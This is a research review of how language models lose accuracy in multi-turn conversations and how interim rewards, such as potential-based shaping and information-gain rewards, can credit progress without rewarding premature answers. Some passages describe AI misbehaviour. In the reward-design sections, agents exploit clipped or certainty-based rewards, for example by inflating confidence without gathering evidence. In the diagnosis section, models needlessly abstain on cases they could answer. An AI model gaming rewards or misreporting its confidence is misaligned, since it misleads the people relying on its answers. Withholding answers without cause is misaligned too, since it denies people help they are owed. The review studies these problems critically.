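*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 complete instructions and split each into short messages. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight. The first message asks only when he will be ready. Later ones add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming, and it can answer, ask a question or discuss the problem at any turn.

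The team tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best runs on each instruction got somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

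For the programming and mathematics tasks, Laban and colleagues grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a complete answer:

| First attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than when they did so in the first fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a premature solution contains wrong guesses about the missing details, which conflict with what the user says later.

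This comparison is observational, because the models chose when to answer. They may answer early on problems they don't recognise as difficult, and they might have failed those problems anyway. The other four tasks can't resolve this, because the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn.

The scoring may also distort the comparison. Each conversation stops at the first right answer, so if Laban and colleagues counted only the turns that took place, a model whose first attempt was right would always land in the last fifth and raise that group's average. They don't specify whether they counted this way. In the conference version of the paper, they explain that each conversation gets the score of its best attempt, which favours models that start answering early because they have more tries.

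### Answers that grow longer

The models' answers also grew longer with each attempt. In programming, database and summary tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, but the last was usually 20% to 300% longer. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to models building on earlier attempts without removing the assumptions in them. The export agent, for example, might guess that the dates need the American format and convert them, then learn that they should stay as they are and add a second conversion to undo the first.

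Even correct answers were bloated when the instructions came piece by piece. Correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the instructions were complete from the start, and correct database queries were 14% longer.

However, earlier answers don't always do harm. In a translation test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received two more sentences of a German document on each turn and translated all the text received so far. They scored about as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't make the existing translation wrong, whereas a new requirement may invalidate an entire program.

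### Models released since the first tests

The effect was still large in 2026, though it varied by task. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. Adding an exchange that didn't change the task lowered it by another 4.4 points. Accuracy also fell by 5.6 points when the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. The models handled the original and revised tasks about equally well when the user stated them directly, so they struggled with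 working out which version still applied. On programming, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

A related failure is to act before the user's conditions have been met. In one task from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the user lists the formal triggers for quarantining a batch of medicine, later mentions only weaker warning signs, and asks for a quarantine plan. The model should withhold the plan. Across 209 long dialogues in Chinese, the best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues selected difficult tasks, many of which test memory, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of an earlier answer.

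### Diagnosis before all the evidence is in

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, controlled when models could commit to an answer. Their benchmark, MINT, contains 1,035 written medical cases, split into pieces such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. They tested 11 models in two ways:

- **Question first.** The model sees the diagnostic question and the possible answers, then receives the evidence one piece at a time. Its instructions tell it to wait until it has enough information. On each turn it can wait, answer or change its answer.
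- **Question last.** The model receives the same pieces in the same order but sees the question only at the end, so it answers once.

The models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of the cases from the question alone, before it had any information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

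Fang and colleagues mainly compare the first answers in the question-first version with the answers in the question-last version. The question-last answers were about 20 points more accurate on average, which shows the danger of acting on a first answer. But they also rest on more evidence, so the gap doesn't show that answering early harms later reasoning.

A better test compares final answers, since by then the model has seen all the evidence in both versions. The table gives results for the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. The last column is the share of wrong first answers that the model had corrected by the end.

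| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 50% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 56% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 15% |

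Answering early did no visible lasting harm to GPT-5-mini or GPT-OSS-20B. Med42-70B finished almost 11 points below what it scored when the question came last, and MedGemma-1.5-4B finished almost 25 points below its own question-last score. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed its answer in only 8% of cases. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, changed its answer in 52% of cases and abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones.

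The two versions also differ in where the question appears, so the comparison is imperfect. A small model may do worse in the question-first version partly because it loses track of a question from many turns earlier.

Fang and colleagues emphasise that commercial models corrected wrong answers 10.6 times as often as they abandoned right ones. Any competent reasoner should show such an imbalance when given more evidence, so the share of errors the models corrected is more informative. GPT-5-mini corrected most of its mistakes, which means its early answers were dangerous mainly to someone who acted on them immediately.

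Holding back also led models to leave some cases undiagnosed, and the accuracy figures exclude those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 21.7% of the question-first cases without a diagnosis, even though it had all the evidence by then. If those cases count as failures, it diagnosed about 73% of patients correctly, versus around 90% when the question came last. MedGemma-27B gave no answer in half of the cases. An instruction to wait can therefore lead to needless abstention, as can a badly chosen reward.

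#### Laboratory results as a lure

To test whether a striking finding leads a model to answer, Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to different points in ten-turn cases. When the results came on the second turn, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75.0% of cases. The figure was 13.9% when they came on the fifth turn and 8.3% when they came on the tenth. Early results had the strongest effect for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, where the model answered immediately in 88.0% of cases, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

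Part of the decline is automatic, because the model has usually answered by the tenth turn. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 36 cases, 25 of them involving diseases diagnosed through laboratory tests, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

Showing laboratory results early changed when GPT-5-mini answered but barely changed its accuracy. Its first answers were correct 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Fang and colleagues warn that showing such evidence early can lower accuracy by up to 23.3%, but the gap of that size in their figures is between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%). The laboratory results came late in both versions.

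### Removing the earlier answer

An early answer could do harm by leaving wrong assumptions in the conversation, which the model later treats as facts. The model might also favour an answer because that answer was its own. Or the early answer may be harmless, and the model may perform worse when information is scattered over many messages. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what the model sees before its final answer.

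Laban and colleagues added a last message that repeated everything the user had said:

| Model | Piece by piece | Piece by piece, then a recap | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, so scattered information was part of the problem. But even when the final message contained everything they needed, the models did much worse than when they received that information without the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation was still hurting their performance, though the harm could have come from the user's fragments as well as the models' answers.

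*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested the effect of earlier answers separately in six models that answer questions about videos. The experiment deleted each model's earlier replies, kept the user's messages and asked for the final answer again. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Video-7B and by 10.0 and 12.1 points for two versions of InternVL3.5. Because deletion also shifts the remaining text, a second test hid the replies from five of the models without moving anything else, and it too recovered part of the lost accuracy. Wrong replies pushed later answers in the wrong direction. Removing the replies did not recover all the lost accuracy, and LLaVA-Video-7B in particular still had trouble with the divided question. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) cites a similar finding by Huang and colleagues that a model's own earlier text is sometimes unnecessary or harmful.

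Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how seeing its first answer affects a model's second choice in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview chose between two answers, received advice from another model and then chose again. The researchers either showed the model its first answer before the second choice or hid it. They couldn't hide a first answer from people, who would remember it. Models that could see their first answer were more confident in it and changed it less often, which the researchers call a choice-supportive bias.

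The same models also gave too much weight, by Bayes' rule, to advice that contradicted them. They were more stubborn when their earlier answer was visible, but they gave way too easily to open disagreement. This may explain why language models can seem both overconfident and easily swayed. In the shop, an agent might ignore a log line that is evidence against its patch but abandon a correct patch as soon as the owner objects.

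Leftover assumptions seem especially important in programming. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) distinguishes acknowledging a correction from acting on it, and finds the clearest gap between the two in coding tasks, where early assumptions become part of the program's structure. Across all tasks, the gap was small. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. A general resistance to revising answers would probably affect every kind of task, not mainly coding.

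#### Stopping the early answer is not always enough

If premature answers caused most of the loss, making a model ask a question instead should remove most of it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) with four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They trained a detector to predict from the model's internal state whether the user had supplied enough information. When the detector predicted that information was missing, the model had to ask a clarifying question.

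Between 74% and 88% of these interventions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of random interventions. The models' success rate was within 8 points of their rate with a perfect detector. Yet the method didn't reliably beat letting the models answer at any time. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly in how models use a clarification once they have it.

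Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reached a similar view through training. They first taught models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to hold back from answering until they had the full problem, but the models held back too often. In a second stage, they trained each model's final answer to a problem given in pieces to match the answer the same model would produce if it received all the pieces in one message. The model's own earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so it learned to answer well despite them.

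The two stages together closed 75% to 100% of the gap on mathematics problems. This required no stronger model to teach the answers, so the models evidently already had the necessary ability. RLAAR, another remedy, uses rewards to teach models when to abstain.

### People who must choose halfway

People also use new evidence differently after they have made a choice. Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, asked volunteers to watch a stream of numbers and estimate its average at the end. Partway through, they had to either judge the average so far or just press a key. After making a judgement, they gave less weight to the numbers that followed, and their final estimates were worse. The key press also interrupted them, so interruption alone doesn't explain the difference. In a second experiment, with visual evidence, making an early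 choice made people less likely to change their minds.

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found a more selective effect. Volunteers judged the direction of a cloud of moving dots, then watched a second cloud and estimated the overall direction of both. They were more sensitive to the second cloud when it agreed with their first judgement than when it contradicted it. The same pattern appeared in a task with numbers.

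In the export example, the agent's belief should move from 0.6 to either 0.93 or 0.14 after its test. Suppose that, after answering "yes", the agent gives every test result only half its proper weight in log-odds. Its belief then moves to 0.82 or 0.33. The average of the two is still close to 0.6, so the agent learns too little from the test but hardly leans towards its first answer.

Now suppose the model gives a "yes" full weight and a "no" half weight. Its belief moves to 0.93 after a "yes" and 0.33 after a "no". Its expected belief is then 0.68, so it drifts predictably towards its first answer. The Martingale Score measures this kind of drift.

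The human experiments resemble Kumaran and colleagues' more than Laban's. The volunteers didn't have to fix a faulty program or reread a wrong assumption, so leftover text can't explain their behaviour. But a person's memory and attention work differently from a language model's, so a similar bias in both doesn't prove a shared cause.

### Runs that agree because they read the same documents

A developer might look for early commitment by running an agent several times and checking whether the runs settle into the same pattern. Mehta and Datta tested this by having Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each with a search tool. They measured how similar the model's internal states were across runs at the fourth step and compared this with how much the runs varied in length.

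Runs varied less on questions with more similar internal states (correlation −0.35). Much of this was because the runs had found the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variation better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, internal states had no significant relationship with variation. The original relationship was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

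Stable runs weren't necessarily right, either. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between runs may therefore come from good evidence, a shared mistake or the same misleading page.

Mehta and Datta then tried to cause commitment directly by adding a prompt at the third step that told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. They compared this with neutral filler text of the same length and with the standard agent. The variation figures are the spread in the number of steps relative to the average.

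| Added text | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Prompt to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Runs with the prompt varied 28% less than runs with the filler. More than half of that gap came from the filler, which made runs more variable than the standard agent's, though not significantly. The prompt reduced variation by 15% compared with the standard agent, but this wasn't statistically significant after Mehta and Datta corrected for multiple comparisons.

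The prompt did not improve accuracy or significantly reduce it. It instructed the agent to settle on a strategy, not to state an answer, so the result doesn't show what effect a wrong interim answer would have had. The agent's accuracy also started above 92%, which left little room for improvement but plenty for a harmful prompt to lower it.

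## Interim rewards that pay for progress instead of early answers

An early answer can do harm by staying in the conversation, and rewarding it can lead an agent to skip a test. To avoid these problems while still using interim scoring, a designer can reward progress towards the right answer, or score interim answers that the agent never sees again.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers often add rewards during an episode to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer first gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

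$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without a discount, $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra rewards over an episode add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer also sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount, the $\gamma$ in the formula makes the terms cancel in the same way.

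In the export example, let the potential be the agent's chance of answering correctly. An agent that answers immediately loses 0.6 in shaping reward, because its potential drops from 0.6 to 0 at the end. An agent that runs the test first gains 0.3 and then loses 0.9 at the end, which also comes to −0.6. The difference between them still comes from the reward for the final answer, which the test raises by 0.3 on average.

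A bonus for each correct interim answer doesn't cancel out. In the earlier two-turn case, the agent lost that bonus if it tested first, which could deter it from testing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that potential differences are the only added rewards that are safe in every environment. Other bonuses can be harmless in particular cases, such as when the agent can test and answer in the same turn.

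Many reward designs for language models don't reset the potential to zero at the end. The agent then keeps $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, so it gets more reward for ending in a better position. In the example, this doubles the value of the test from 0.3 to 0.6. If the potential is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true answer, the total is the agent's final logarithmic score minus its initial one, as in Hanson's payments for improving a public forecast. Such a reward can change the best policy, but it does so by making evidence more attractive.

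### Rewarding questions that raise belief in the truth

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026) applies this idea to 20 Questions. The agent asks yes/no questions to find a secret word, and a larger language model answers them. The agent never sees a list of possible words, and it wins if it names the secret word within 20 turns.

Their method, ΔBelief-RL, works as follows:

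1. After each reply, the training program reads the probability $b_t$ that the agent's own model gives to the secret word. The agent doesn't have to state a guess, and reading the probability doesn't use up a turn.
2. The program compares this with the probability before the question, using $\Delta\text{Belief}_t=\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}$.
3. It sets any negative value to zero and multiplies the rest by a weight $\lambda$.
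4. It adds the result to the reward for winning and to penalties for extra turns, repeated questions and invalid output.
5. It compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in 15 other attempts, and strengthens or weakens the question accordingly.

Because of the logarithm, a question early in the game can earn as much reward as one near the end. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns the same reward as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5, although in the first case the agent is still far from being able to answer.

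Auzina and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on 433 new words. Both models had first learned from example games. The baseline uses the final result to assign the same advantage to every turn of an attempt.

| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Reinforcement learning, one advantage per attempt | 16.54% | 24.36% |
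| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Another table in the paper lists 35.65% for the larger model, so the figure seems to vary by a point or two. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times as large but did not have this training, succeeded 14.35% of the time.

The trained agents asked fewer questions per game and repeated themselves less than the baseline, even though the baseline's reward also penalized extra turns. When Auzina and colleagues extended the game to 50 turns, the larger agent's lead over the baseline grew to 26 percentage points, so the agent had learned more than how to finish quickly.

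The skill also transferred to tasks outside the training set. On a single attempt, the larger agent beat the baseline by 12.6 points at guessing a user's home city, 28.5 points at solving a murder mystery with five suspects, and 11.1 points at diagnosing a customer's problem. In one customer case, a car shook while idling. The agent asked about the engine's parts until it reached the worn mount, while the baseline spent several turns on the make of the car and ran out of questions.

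The link between the reward and these gains is clearer for the larger model because its belief in the right word rose faster after training. The smaller model's belief rose about as fast as before, but its success rate went up by almost 15 points, so it may have improved in another way, such as by repeating fewer questions.

#### Too much weight on progress

Training worked best with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, was stable at 0.05 and collapsed at 0.5 or above. Auzina and colleagues give a win 2 points, while the change in log-probability on a single turn ranged from about −22 to 24. With a weight of 0.1, the most informative question adds 2.4 points, slightly more than a win. With a weight of 0.5, it adds 12, so winning becomes a minor part of the reward.

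#### What clipping at zero costs

Clipping negative values to zero breaks the cancellation. Suppose the agent's belief in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.5. Without clipping, it loses $\log 2$ and then gains $\log 2$, for a total of zero. With clipping, it loses nothing on the way down and gains $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on the way back, although its belief in the truth is no higher than at the start. In principle, an agent could repeat this as often as the episode allows.

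Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe the classic example of this fault. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Auzina and colleagues report no such loop, and the fall in repeated questions is evidence against one. Several features of their design probably help:

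- At a weight of 0.1, the loop from 0.5 to 0.25 and back earns 0.07 points. If each turn deducts the 0.05 points they list, the two turns deduct 0.10. The loop would pay only if the belief fell by a factor of more than about 2.7.
- They judge each turn by its own progress and the final result. A question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the later recovery, so training does not directly reinforce the whole loop.
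- In 20 Questions, a truthful reply can rule out only wrong words. An ideal reasoner's belief in the secret word would therefore never fall, and clipping would have nothing to remove.

The last feature is absent when evidence is noisy. The export agent's test is wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong result sharply lowers the agent's belief in the true answer. Under the logarithmic score, the test is worth 0.355 when both rises and falls in that belief count. Clipping raises this to 0.51 by removing the penalty for falls, so it overvalues unreliable evidence even when the agent isn't trying to exploit the reward.

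Auzina and colleagues nevertheless had a good practical reason to clip the negative values. When they kept them, the penalties for large drops in belief outweighed the reward for winning, and training went noticeably worse. Clipping made training more reliable, but it gave up the theoretical guarantee.

#### Paying for movement

Rewarding any movement of belief has a related fault, which is that the reward can depend on how the evidence arrives. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with four unknown coin flips, which have sixteen equally likely outcomes. The agent can learn all four flips at once, or learn only three, one at a time.

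Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning everything at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen to 0, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single coin flip always produces a change of 1, so three flips in sequence earn 3, and the agent earns more by learning less. A reward for information gives 4 bits for learning everything and 3 bits for the three flips, so it correctly favours learning everything, as does the Brier score. Viteri and colleagues prove that any reward based on the change in a smooth, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs has this property when the number of possibilities is finite and none starts with a probability of zero. The same functions produce strictly proper scoring rules.

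### Rewards for each search

Researchers have built similar rewards for agents that answer questions with a search engine. The methods differ in whose belief they measure and when they measure it.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original theory. It uses the log-probability of a correct answer as the potential, but computes it with a frozen copy of the agent that is refreshed from time to time. An agent rewarded for improving its own forecast benefits from a bad starting forecast. It can't lower that forecast during a search, because the forecast is measured before the search begins, but training could in principle make the model start lower. Using a fixed copy prevents this. The proof also sets the final potential to zero so that the extra rewards cancel.

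With a 7-billion-parameter model and at most four searches, TIPS answered 41.7% of questions correctly across seven tests, compared with 37.3% for PPO with outcome reward alone and 28.5% for GRPO. The gain was much larger on sets that require combining facts, such as HotpotQA (34.5% to 43.0%), than on Natural Questions (42.0% to 43.4%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average was only about three points above the better baseline. Since the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, any benefit must come from helping training find a better policy. The training curves support this, because GRPO collapsed and PPO declined late in training, while TIPS kept its accuracy.

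A simpler turn-level reward, for correct use of the search tool, did worse than no turn-level reward. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues trained reached 29.5% accuracy, almost eight points below PPO with outcome reward alone. An agent can use the tool correctly without getting any closer to an answer.

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads the belief from the agent itself and gives the final turn the ordinary outcome reward. Both methods compare the belief just before and just after a search, so they can undervalue evidence that becomes useful only later. Suppose the export agent finds a server's name in one log and needs it to locate the file with the error. Finding the name barely changes the agent's belief about the cause, so the search receives almost no reward.

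*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by assigning credit only after all the searches are complete. It deletes one search and its results, keeps everything else, and measures how much the probability of the true answer falls. The search for the server's name would now get credit, because the later evidence makes less sense without it. Across seven question sets, LOTAPO averaged 32.6% correct, 5.3 points more than Wang and colleagues' method in the same experiment. However, if two searches find the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so neither gets much credit.

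#### Progress in attempts that fail

These rewards also give credit to attempts that end in a wrong answer, which is part of their purpose. *TSPO* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 51,713 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. The model found text containing the right answer in 35,737 of them but answered correctly in only 10,092 of those. The other 25,645 make up about 62% of all failures, yet outcome reward gives them the same zero as attempts in which the model found nothing. At least 40% of GRPO's training groups contained only wrong answers, so the model learned nothing from them.

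Ma and colleagues give a failed attempt partial reward for every turn up to the one where the right answer first appears in the search results. This raised average accuracy by 13.6% relative to the strongest baseline with the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 24% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The reward is cruder than one based on a change in belief, because it also rewards useless searches that come before the one that finds the answer. The reward also depends on matching text, so it would be useless for a yes/no question.

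Credit for failed attempts can also obscure what the agent is supposed to achieve. *CIGPO* (2026), another method that rewards information gain, reports an average accumulated gain of 4.06 for attempts with correct answers and 2.10 for those with wrong answers. Attempts that scored zero because their output broke the required format gained 2.97. Correct attempts may have gained the most partly because they were on easier questions.

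One design adds an explicit rule against premature answers. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) rewards the agent for the increase in the potential when it records a useful new fact, and shares that reward with the search that found the fact. If the agent answers before recording any facts, its final reward is zero even when the answer is right. The export agent would get no reward for a lucky guess, so it would have to search first. The disadvantage is that an agent must also search for things it already knows.

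Information gain can guide training without being a reward for each step. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which unfinished attempts get more computation, and reward finished attempts mostly for correctness. Accuracy was 2.9% higher than the strongest baselines with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8% higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. Because finished attempts are not rewarded for information gain itself, an agent has much less reason to pursue it for its own sake.

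### Scoring answers that the agent never sees

Some designs reward early answers and still avoid most of the harm. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AnytimeReasoner, a method that trains such a model on mathematics problems, with the aim that it can give a good answer whenever a user interrupts it.

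The model first thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. The program then makes copies of this text that stop after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. From each copy, the model writes four short summaries, each containing an answer, and the program scores them against the known solution. The summaries are never added to the thinking, so a wrong answer at 2,000 tokens can't mislead the model at 4,000 in the way that premature solutions may have misled models in Laban's conversations.

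The reward for the thinking is a weighted average of these scores,

$$J=\sum_j P_j\,r(z_{\le b_j}),$$

where $z_{\le b_j}$ is the thinking up to budget $b_j$, $r$ is the average score of its summaries and $P_j$ is the weight of that budget. To decide which parts of the thinking deserve credit, the method compares the scores after each part with the scores at earlier cuts and with other attempts at the same problem. A stretch of thinking gets credit when the answers after it are better than those before it. Once the answer is right, further thinking gets little.

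Qi and colleagues tried three sets of weights with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. Accuracy at all budgets is the mean accuracy over 32 cut-off points.

| Reward for the thinking | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, last cut only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
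| AnytimeReasoner, later cuts count more | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, all cuts count equally | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Every version beat GRPO at every budget, but the version that rewarded the thinking only for its full-length answer already had most of the advantage. That version still trained the summaries at all four cuts and used the improved comparisons, so these parts explain much of the gain. Rewarding the thinking for early answers added about one point across all budgets and lowered the full-length result by at most 0.2 points. This is good evidence that this reward did no harm here, but weaker evidence that it helped.

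Qi and colleagues also tested early scoring separately, with GRPO's usual handling of the summaries. Accuracy improved on average and at the full budget, and the model thought for less time. They compared this with two length penalties, one of which reduced the reward for a right answer by up to 20% as the thinking grew longer. The penalties also shortened the thinking, but they lowered accuracy and made training unstable. A length penalty deducts points for useful thinking as well as for waste. With early scoring, the model loses nothing by thinking longer as long as its answer stays right, and it gets more reward only by reaching that answer sooner.

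A 7-billion-parameter version improved its average score across budgets by up to five points. At full length, it scored higher than GRPO for most of training, though the results varied a lot.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the method can change which policy is best. Qi and colleagues prove that if the summaries are as good as possible, the average accuracy over all cuts can't exceed the accuracy at full length. Raising the average therefore raises a lower bound on final accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee the best final accuracy. Suppose a quick strategy for solving problems is right 70% of the time at every cut, and a thorough one is right 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the time. With equal weights, the quick strategy scores 70 and the thorough one 67.5, so training would favour the strategy that ends up 20 points worse. Giving the four cuts weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 raises the thorough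 strategy's score to 76, so training would favour it instead.

Each problem in the experiments also contained everything the model needed, so there was no outside evidence to gather. Sun's AutoSearch is closer to the export agent's situation because it scores interim answers while the agent is still searching. It removed many searches without lowering average accuracy.

### Tasks without a known answer

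All of these methods let the agent continue after the program has measured its progress, and none uses up one of its searches to get an interim answer. They also compare the agent's position with an earlier one, so an agent that keeps repeating a lucky guess gets little or no new credit. They all need the true answer during training, because the program can't measure whether a belief has moved towards the truth without it.

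Some tasks have no single correct answer to measure progress against. Many different patches could repair the export, so a model that gives the reference patch a low probability may be about to write another that works just as well. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that training towards one reference answer could reduce the variety of a model's answers. Running the project's tests on interim patches would avoid this, but only if the tests cover what the owner wants.

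A designer who doesn't know the right answer could reward the agent for becoming less uncertain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines information gain this way, and notes that evidence never increases an ideal reasoner's uncertainty on average, though a misleading document can in a single case. Its training reward, however, measures support for the right answer. An agent could easily exploit a reward for certainty alone. The export agent could raise its belief from 0.6 to 0.99 without opening a log and earn more than an agent that ran the test and honestly reported 0.93.

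Rewarding surprise is no safer. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or turn on a display of random digits and colours. An agent rewarded for hard-to-predict observations always chooses the display, because it stays unpredictable forever, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

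A third option is to have another model score each step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, warn that these scores are often biased, and use the judging model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Of 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems, 88% contained at least one correct step before that mistake. Rewarding those steps improved results, but identifying the failed attempts still requires the correct final answer.

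Questions are a little easier to assess. AREW labels a question as useful if the reply contains new information, which a program can often check without knowing the answer to the whole problem. If the owner replies that the export should use day-month-year dates, the question was informative whatever caused the fault. But new information isn't always relevant, and an agent rewarded for every new fact could earn points by asking questions unrelated to the fault.

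## Training agents to ask before they act

Language models seldom ask a question unless their instructions tell them to. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 queries sent to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information. They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing information from complete queries. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 replied with a question to 10.8% of such very vague queries, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two human judges wanted a question for all 50 of the very vague queries they read, but they also saw the complete versions, so they knew exactly what was missing.

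Products that ask clarifying questions may ask very few. Liu and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from web searches, asked only one.

### How much a question can recover

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of asking on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A language model plays the client and has the full requirements. The coding agent questions the client, decides when to stop asking, and then builds the software without further help. A project counts as a success only if it passes every acceptance test.

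| Agent | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost through missing information and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. The best of the nine agents, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects after asking questions. The agents still later misdescribed between 2.8% and 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

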